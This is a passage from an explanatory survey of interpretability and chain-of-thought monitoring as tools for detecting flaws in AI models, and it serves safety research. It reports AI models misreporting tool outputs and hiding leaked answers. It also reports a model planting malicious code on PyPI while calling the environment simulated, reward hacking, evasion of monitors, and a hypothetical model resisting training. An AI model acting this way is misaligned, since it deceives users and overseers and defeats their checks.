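The diagram describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing features in the original and checking whether the effects match the diagram. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

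Such tests confirm the broad outline better than the details. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of switching off the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but the errors grew considerably over later layers.

### Addition without carrying

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once, according to Lindsey and colleagues. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another uses only the last digits, and its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these paths give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit.

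The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and the model presumably learned to describe it from human explanations in its training data. Its ability to add developed separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right.

The sum is correct, but the explanation is flawed if we expect it to describe the method the model used. Readers have no reason to suspect the explanation, because the method it describes is sound and does lead to 95. Researchers therefore first detected the mismatch between the explanation and the method in this model by examining its circuit. But other researchers had already found that language models add by combining rough rules, so this flaw was easier to anticipate than most unknown ones.

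A circuit can also expose a weakness in how a model calculates. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured how much each connection in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, mattered for addition problems with numbers of different lengths. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five families, each with similar circuits. Problems with the longer number first mostly belonged to a different family from those with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy also depended on the order, in some cases by more than 20 per cent. Sun had reason to expect this gap from the circuits, but a tester would have found it with much less effort by swapping the numbers.

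### Working backwards from a hint

Claude 3.5 Haiku can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that required multiplying this cosine by 5, and said the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, with 0.8 as the value of the cosine. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. Features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 fed into a feature for 0.8. When the researchers suppressed any of these groups of features, the model moved away from 0.8.

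If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so anyone with a calculator could see that the number was wrong. The number alone doesn't show whether the model had rounded badly, guessed or fitted its derivation to the hint, but the graphs could distinguish such cases. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as it claimed. When given the cosine problem without a hint, the model claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

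The model's outputs also supported the diagnosis. When the researchers varied the answer that the user suggested, the model's derivation in the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested answer, while in the square-root problem the model kept computing 8. Someone who suspected the hint could therefore have detected the flaw without a graph, and larger experiments on hints that models use but don't mention rely on similar comparisons. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about the result before they made the graph, and they acknowledge that a real audit would be harder. The graph's main contribution was to show the division by 5. It doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

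To detect such flaws without a prior guess, a monitor would have to compare circuits with written reasoning automatically. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector that does this. Tracing every token would take too much computation, so the detector selects a few from each sentence, prioritizing tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed what followed. It traces a circuit for each sentence and uses these circuits to map how the sentences relate to each other. It builds a second map from the model's average activations over each written sentence. The detector treats a large difference between the maps as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful.

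The detector outperformed the existing methods it was tested against on four datasets. However, the datasets label reasoning as unfaithful based on observable signals, so these results don't show that the detector would catch an explanation like the carried 1, in which a reader can see no sign of unfaithfulness.

### The tool that returned 492

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that it sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to run the calculation with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user but also instructed the model to report results accurately.

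Automated tests of behaviour revealed the flaw first, since anyone can detect it by comparing the tool's output with the model's reply. The researchers still didn't know why the model did it. A sparse autoencoder showed features for bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

The attribution graph suggested that the wrong report came from competition between two numbers, and it contained no plan to deceive. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active there before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the next token when the model wrote its reply, but the model attended more strongly to the earlier answer.

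The model did show signs of deception, but they appeared too late to explain the number. The deception features became active on tokens after the model had written 491, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the activation verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception at the misreported answer but not before it. When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model apparently detected the discrepancy once it had made the false statement.

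A careful reader of the features could have made part of this correction without a graph, by noticing the timing. The graph added an explanation of what did happen, which matters for the remedy. Developers would need to look for the same motive elsewhere if the model had planned to deceive, but if one number merely outcompeted another, training the model to point out surprising tool results might be enough. An intervention, such as suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then reported 492, would strengthen the explanation, but neither account describes one.

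Even on the innocent reading, the model broke the norm of honest reporting. It gave the user a false account of what the tool had returned and didn't correct it, although its activations linked the statement with deception. Anthropic found no evidence that the habit spread to other kinds of deception but regards that possibility as a theoretical concern.

### Separating profession from gender

Circuits can also guide a repair. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fit gender as well as they fit profession. On balanced test data, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession about 62 per cent of the time and their gender about 87 per cent.

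The researchers traced the classifier's circuit using sparse autoencoder features and found 67 that mattered. They read examples of what activated each one and judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Many of these responded to gendered language. When the researchers switched off the 55 features, the classifier's accuracy on professions rose to nearly 90 per cent, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. When they retrained it on the same ambiguous data with the features still off, its accuracy on professions was about 93 per cent, roughly the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

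These features came from a circuit, unlike those that Fel and colleagues flagged for chest drains, so the list contained only features that affected the classifier's answer. A person reading it could recognise gendered words as irrelevant without already suspecting gender, so the method could in principle detect a flaw that nobody knew about. It didn't do so in this experiment, because the researchers had created the shortcut themselves. They also didn't measure how many features the same readers would have rejected in a sound classifier.

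A repair can fail if a flaw has more than one cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One of these biases favoured recipes with chocolate. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features representing the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths ran directly from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate", presumably because training had so often rewarded adding chocolate to recipes.

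Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weak path made the difference on this prompt, though it might not on another. The graph shows two things to fix, which the answer alone doesn't reveal. But the researchers didn't detect the flaw from the graph, since they already knew what the model had learned to do.

### Concept circuits in image models

For image models, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* proposes a way to find shortcuts that nobody has named. The method trains a cross-layer transcoder on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The transcoder's weights are the same for every image, so they give a general map of how strongly one visual concept can influence another. A second map, made for a single image, shows which of these connections the model used for its answer.

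Some strong connections in the general map have no practical effect. The features share a limited number of dimensions, so two unrelated features can have a large weight between them by accident. If they are never active together, this weight never influences an answer. The method therefore multiplies each weight by how often both features are active in the same images:

adjusted weight = P(both features active) × w_st.

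To check the map, the researchers took the ten most important concepts for a class, replaced each one's activity with its average value, and measured how often the model still recognised the class. They repeated this for 50 object classes.

| Model | Unchanged | Random concepts removed | Top ten by adjusted weight removed | Top ten by raw weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
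| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Standard classifier | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The adjusted weights identified concepts that mattered in all three models, though the effect was much smaller for DINO. To search for shortcuts, the method compares the strength of the connection between two concepts with how often they occur together. For example, if a model strongly links "bamboo" to a bird that rarely appears near bamboo, the link probably doesn't reflect the bird itself. This comparison needs no human labels, so it could detect a shortcut that no one had noticed before.

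Accidental connections are also strong links between concepts that rarely occur together, so each flagged link needs a further test, such as removing the concept and observing the answer. If every picture of the bird in the audited data contains bamboo, the two concepts always occur together and the link looks normal. The method then misses the flaw, as an ordinary test set would, unless someone supplies images in which the correlation is weaker. The researchers also corrected errors on Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which backgrounds mislead bird classifiers, by changing the map for a single image. They report an improvement of 11 per cent over earlier methods.

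### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways a graph can fail. In one example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because B was next to the right year, but not how the model had recognised that year. The important step happened in the attention patterns, which the method had frozen.

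In another prompt, a user asked for password-stealing code in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no readable content and no inputs to trace, so the researchers couldn't identify what triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are likely to cause the same problem in an audit, because the transcoder learns mostly from ordinary text.

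A graph also normally omits inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. If the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the facts, it may invent an answer because these features are inactive. A researcher has to suspect this and add the inactive features to see it in a graph.

For these reasons, a graph without signs of a flaw is weak evidence that the model is sound. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem should reduce suspicion only very modestly. The time needed to read each graph also limits how many a monitor can check. A trained person may spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes, but usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, and testing it takes longer.

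### How far a circuit generalises

An overseer who finds a flawed circuit on one prompt will want to know whether the model uses it on others. Li and Subramani tested this on five small language models with six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They used two automatic methods to extract a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then checked how much of each circuit recurred across examples and whether disabling it reduced performance on its own task more than on the others.

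The answers depended on the size of the nodes. When the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the components that appeared in at least half the examples made up a median of 89 per cent of each circuit with one method and 78 per cent with the other. But these circuits were not very specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. When the nodes were single neurons, the circuits were much more specific, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4 per cent of each circuit.

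Both results are a problem for oversight. A circuit of large components looks much the same whatever the model is doing, so it may also look the same in flawed and sound models. A circuit of neurons found on one prompt may not appear on the next. Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits made of features are neither consistent nor specific.

These findings count against assuming that the same circuit explains every case of backward reasoning, but they don't refute the diagnosis of the cosine problem, which concerned one prompt and was supported by interventions. Some individual features clearly do recur in different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where it helped the model predict the publication year, 1995. When they replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

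### Different circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number in either. The circuits their two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits one of these methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If a suspicious component appears in only one method's circuit, a monitor can't tell from the circuits alone whether the other method missed it or it was never important.

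Attribution graphs also depend on the kind of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer on an analogy about capital cities. The average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. A chain of seven "Copenhagen" features in the graph from the separate transcoders collapsed into features in the first layer of the cross-layer graph.

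The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits a pattern in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly strengthened each other. If the original model contains that pattern, the shorter graph describes a different mechanism that gives the same answer. The transcoder learns to reproduce each layer's output, but its training doesn't require it to keep the intermediate steps. A flaw in one of those steps could therefore be missing from the graph even if the transcoder reproduces the output perfectly.

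Two models can also solve the same problem in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues cite work on small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks place the numbers on a circle and add their angles, a method called the Clock. Others use the Pizza method, which starts from the average of the two points. Both give correct answers, so a monitor can't infer the circuit from the behaviour. A monitor trained to recognise a flaw by its circuit in one model could also miss the flaw in a model that implements it differently.

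## Flaws visible in written reasoning

Reading a circuit can take a trained researcher an hour or two. A language model's chain of thought is in words, so other language models can read it in bulk. In a 2026 investigation, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts.

Written reasoning may also contain things that a model keeps out of its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that developers mostly train reasoning models by rewarding good final answers, without grading the reasoning. A model may therefore write down in its reasoning an intention, such as a plan to cheat, that training would penalise in an answer.

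### Legible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

A chain of thought is legible if a person can read and follow it. A legible chain of thought may not be faithful (true to the computation behind the answer) or monitorable (useful for catching the misbehaviour in question), and it can have one of these two properties without the other.

Legibility is the easiest to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to grade reasoning for legibility and coverage (whether the text contains every step a user would need to reach the same answer). It grades only correct answers to hard questions. Five models from 2025 scored 97 to almost 100 per cent for legibility and 95 to 99 per cent for coverage.

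Reasoning can score high on both measures and still be unfaithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That explanation would presumably get full marks, because anyone can follow it to 95, but the model had added the numbers in a different way.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be monitorable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), where CoT stands for chain of thought. A model receives a hard problem and a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. The model invented the dream but wrote out all the arithmetic from the clue, so a monitor can tell that it never solved the problem.

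Monitorability also depends on the monitor. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), it must be capable enough, avoid colluding with the model it watches, and resist being misled by biased reasoning. A model can do well on every measure of reasoning quality and still evade its monitor.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

A model's misbehavior is often explicit in its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack" from models that were exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

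In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the task. Monitors that read the model's reasoning outperformed monitors that read only its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning monitors in that study as highly reliable, although training a model against such a monitor taught it to hide its intentions.

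*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors on AI agents that were pursuing a hidden side task. Access to an agent's reasoning improved detection when the agent wrote about the side task there but its actions showed no trace of it. The main experiments still used monitors that saw only actions, because the reasoning isn't always available or trustworthy.

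One unstaged case involved an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the task instructions forbade the model to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without telling anyone about the leak. It also widened the confidence interval around the number, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

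Someone who saw only the submission would have found an accurate estimate with a sensible margin of error. A suspicious reader of the action record could have matched the submitted number to the search results. But the model explained why it had made the interval that wide only in its reasoning. Its activations helped to distinguish the accident from the cover-up, because no worrying features were active when it wrote the query, while features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared.

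Anthropic's summary of what seems to be the same episode differs on one point, saying that the model tried to solve the problem independently while making sure that its answer wasn't too accurate. In both versions, the model wrote down its intention to disguise what it knew. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts and none from the final version of the model, although these figures exclude any cover-ups that the monitoring missed.

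### Hints that models use without mentioning

In other experiments, models left out the real reason for an answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes tests in which Anthropic researchers gave models hard multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Models that used the hint often did not mention it in their reasoning.

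METR argued that such hints are too easy, because a model can take in "the answer is A" without needing to write anything about it. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some requiring several steps of arithmetic or a small puzzle, and paired them with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It also tested how well each model could work out each clue without written reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model then gave the right solution at most 1 per cent of the time.

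In 21,272 runs with difficult clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. Even with these clues, the models didn't reliably admit to using them, but they did write out the steps.

METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. o3 recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that had not, an advantage of about 0.96. It still caught about 99 per cent when the clue was so simple that the original model didn't need to write anything about it, because a reader could see that the model had never derived its answer.

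METR's results are strong evidence that unfaithful reasoning can be monitored, but the conditions were favourable. The models couldn't solve the problems themselves, so using a clue left a visible gap in the solution. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have led the models to mention clues more often. If only one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for every real case.

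Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticise the hint tests for a different reason. These tests count reasoning as unfaithful whenever it doesn't mention the hint, but many of the same texts were faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. Allowing models to write more raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning. That reasoning is part of the computation that produces the answer, but a monitor still can't learn from it that there was a hint.

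### Influences that nobody asked the model to hide

A hint's influence is harder to detect when it sways a choice between two reasonable answers, because it leaves no gap in the argument. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested such cases on seven reasoning models. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention in passing that people have criticised one of the airlines for its labour practices. In a second version, the user tells the model to act on that detail and hide that it did so.

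The monitor, based on GPT-5, read the reasoning and was told exactly which detail to look for. The table shows how often it detected that detail's influence, counting only cases where the detail had changed the model's behaviour.

| Task | Casual remark | Casual remark, with a prompt to ignore side details | Instruction to act and conceal | Same instruction, with a prompt to evade a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
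| Everyday choices | 16% | 5% | 62% | 52% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% | 25% | 68% | 17% |
| Multiple-choice questions, with the hint in the position of earlier answers | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | not tested | 60% | 49% |
| Choice of a software library | 93% | 57% | 94% | 69% |

In the first and third tasks, the monitor did much better when the user had told the model to hide the influence, because the models tended to repeat that instruction in their reasoning. A casual remark could affect the choice without the model mentioning it. Many tests of reasoning monitors use models that have been ordered to do something secretly, so they may overestimate how well monitoring works on flaws that arise without such an order.

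In everyday choices, a prompt to ignore side details and concentrate on practical matters such as price and timing hardly reduced how often the remark changed the answer, but it cut detection from 16 to 5 per cent. A developer who judged the prompt by reading the reasoning would think it had removed most of the bias.

Some of the missed cases are open to interpretation. Models sometimes discussed the detail and then explicitly dismissed it, so the monitor had to decide whether to believe the dismissal. For the three Claude models, the monitor could read only summaries of the reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't provide the full text.

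A more capable monitor may not help much. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) replaced a weak monitor with a stronger one, and two measures of monitoring performance rose by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. In a task where the flaw was a bias about a model's identity, the stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weak one, because the reasoning rarely mentioned identity.

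### A simulation that was the real internet

The monitors in these experiments failed because the reasoning didn't mention the influence. In a real incident, Claude Mythos 5 discussed the crucial question repeatedly and kept giving the wrong answer.

Anthropic had asked the model to break into a fictional company as a security exercise. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open. The model decided to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It spent most of its nearly 1,900 actions getting an account there. Fifteen outside systems installed its package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

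Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the output of each action separately to other copies of the model, and they judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, or 1 per cent of its actions. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the model had been told that there was no internet access and the copies hadn't. But the model also explained away very strong evidence, such as when security scanners installed its package and it took them for scripted actors.

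Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it strengthened the signs of a real network just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays both with and without the stronger signs. If it had been proceeding because it thought the network was simulated, these doubts should have made it go ahead less often. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

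The activations gave weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. In 234 actions, the model explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of those actions, the activation verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic doesn't treat this as decisive, because verbalizers can invent things.

The model's reasoning also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested, which read reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. They missed this incident because the model's text led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Classifiers that screen for cyberattacks would have blocked it. A monitor that accepts the model's description of its situation can do worse than one that never sees that description, even though it could in principle ignore the reasoning and judge the actions alone.

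Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake. Their first report, in July 2026, relied on the model's written reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. They later wrote that they shouldn't have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on its own statements.

A sceptical reader could have found some clues in the text. The model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real and unacceptable attack, before deciding that the network was probably simulated. A monitor that compared the model's conclusions with the evidence might have detected how often it dismissed signs that the network was real.

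### The necessity argument

Some researchers expect monitoring to work better for the most dangerous behaviour than for small biases. Their argument has three premises:

1. Misbehaviour that is hard to carry out needs long reasoning.
2. A model has to write long reasoning down.
3. A monitor can read what the model has written.

If all three are true, a monitor should be able to catch hard misbehaviour even if it misses easier kinds.

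Premise 1 is plausible for schemes that require planning and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that other dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially as companies entrust AI systems with more important tasks. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes testing the premise by checking whether a model can still perform a dangerous task when it isn't allowed to reason in writing. The test has to prevent the model from moving its reasoning into its answer. It can also underestimate the model's ability, because the model may fail on purpose.

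More capable models also seem able to do more reasoning silently. Duzan and Stickland rewrote some of their remarks as chains of facts that a model had to connect, such as an airline's contractor whose own contractor had withheld pay. Most models needed written reasoning when a chain had six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not need it until a chain had 15. If this trend continues, premise 1 will cover fewer kinds of misbehaviour.

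Premise 2 rests on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of reasoning. A plan with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, would then need at least ten tokens, and the model would have to pass intermediate results through its text. Models built to pass their internal states back without writing would not have this limit.

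*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) provides the main experimental support. When acting on a hint required several steps of arithmetic, the models no longer used the hint without revealing it. When asked to evade a monitor, models succeeded only with detailed strategies or repeated attempts. These results support premises 2 and 3 together, since the models wrote down the necessary steps in a form that the monitor could read. METR's runs with difficult clues also support both premises.

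Duzan and Stickland got a weaker result with their chains of facts. In everyday choices, the share of changed answers that the monitor detected rose from 12 to 51 per cent when the model had to connect the facts. It rose from 6 to 76 per cent for Opus 4.5 but only from 31 to 33 per cent for Grok 3 Mini. The monitor still missed about half overall, even though the models needed written reasoning to make the connection.

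The high legibility scores also support premise 3, but the Mythos 5 incident shows that a monitor can read every word and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Necessary reasoning that leaves out an influence

Bürger and colleagues tested whether a model that has to write down long reasoning will include the part that matters to the monitor. The three premises assume this without stating it.

They gave language models records of thyroid patients and asked for one of ten diagnoses. To measure the influence of a fact such as the patient's sex, they deleted it and compared the results. If p₁ is the probability of the correct diagnosis with the fact and p₀ the probability without it, then

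R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced. For example, if deleting the fact lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, it influenced at least 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent, of the correct answers. Another model read the reasoning and judged how often it used the fact. The monitorability score is this share divided by R, with a maximum of 1. If the reasoning used the fact in only 1 per cent of the correct answers, the score in this example would be 0.05.

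To make sure the written reasoning was necessary, the researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A record entry labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never presented either as a reason for the diagnosis, so both scores were close to zero.

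One possible explanation is that the model worked out most of the diagnosis in writing and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer. When inserted this late, the patient's sex had only about 7 per cent of its full effect, and the thyroxine entry had 14 per cent. The facts therefore affected the answer mostly by changing the written reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava had found for unmentioned hints.

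Premise 2 is still true as stated after this result, because the models did need to write. But the argument now needs a stronger premise, that the misbehaviour itself requires a long stretch of dedicated reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when this is true, and they think it was probably true in Emmons and colleagues' experiments.

The experiments are limited evidence about dangerous behaviour, because the largest model had 31 billion parameters and the influences were harmless. A patient's sex can be legitimate medical evidence, so the flaw lies in leaving it out of the explanation. The researchers also assume that a fact with a consistent effect is important enough to mention, although it might change only decisions that were already close. Still, one clear failure shows that necessary reasoning doesn't guarantee monitorability.

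Bürger and colleagues describe how a more serious flaw could take the same form. Suppose a model wants to keep its current preferences and knows that it is in training. It receives a request that may be harmful, and it needs written reasoning to decide. Its wish to avoid being changed makes it slightly readier to comply at many points in that reasoning, until it answers a request that it would otherwise have refused. The model never writes about deceiving its developers, so a monitor that looks for such a plan won't find one.

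## The same flaw examined at several levels

When researchers find a flaw in a model's activations, they often can't tell whether a careful look at the outputs would have revealed it too. A fair comparison needs a flaw known to be present and monitors who search for it with different kinds of access. To get this, researchers usually train the flaw into a model deliberately.

### A hidden objective and four teams

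The model that recommended chocolate for soup came from an experiment of this kind. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, and to conceal this aim. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. Some biases were harmless, like the one for chocolate, but another was against advising users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why.

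The researchers then held an auditing game, a contest in which auditors search for a planted flaw without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This result is weak evidence about individual tools, because teams differ in skill and can't play again once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can play as often as needed. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools solved the game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

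Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, which included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data, in which case the win is better evidence for the value of access to the data than for the value of examining the model at the level of concepts.

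The model's outputs also revealed some information about the flaw. In the original model, 1.2 per cent of samples mentioned reward-model biases when researchers had it write the user's next message, and 11.4 per cent did when it continued a text about a strangely behaving assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist interrogation. Both methods failed almost completely on this copy, as did an automated interrogator that had been given the secret.

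One sparse-autoencoder feature in the copy was still active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it added needless decimal places or recommended a film. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study. But the researchers already knew what the biases were when they picked it from the 20 strongest features. In the unmodified Llama, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have passed over it. The researchers aren't sure it would have helped.

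### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the original model with an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words. They trained the verbalizer only on general text, but it started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. Agents that could only talk to the model and use the verbalizer identified the hidden objective. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as an instance of "known reward model biases".

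The verbalizer also improved the success rate of agents with full access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not help in either case. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it revealed the habits but not their common cause.

How much the verbalizer helped depended on what else the agents had. Some could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents. They found the documents almost immediately, and the verbalizer added nothing. They even did better than agents with all the data, who mostly searched the later stages because they expected the problem to come from there.

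The verbalizer was also trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When the researchers trained one on a later layer, its descriptions included particular biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the rules for judging the agents' reports to give more credit to evidence from inside the model, because they found that the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they graded by hand. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce that kind of evidence.

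In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get the model itself to describe its flaw. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained on hundreds of models with known habits, that makes a model describe its own habits when asked. Installing it requires white-box access, but the output is ordinary text. Across 100 general questions, answers from the public copy of the flawed model disclosed 2 of the 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it. None of the answers mentioned that the model was trying to please reward models.

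The two tools revealed different parts of the flaw. The verbalizer helped agents connect the habits to their cause but didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The adapter brought out more habits but not the cause.

### AuditBench

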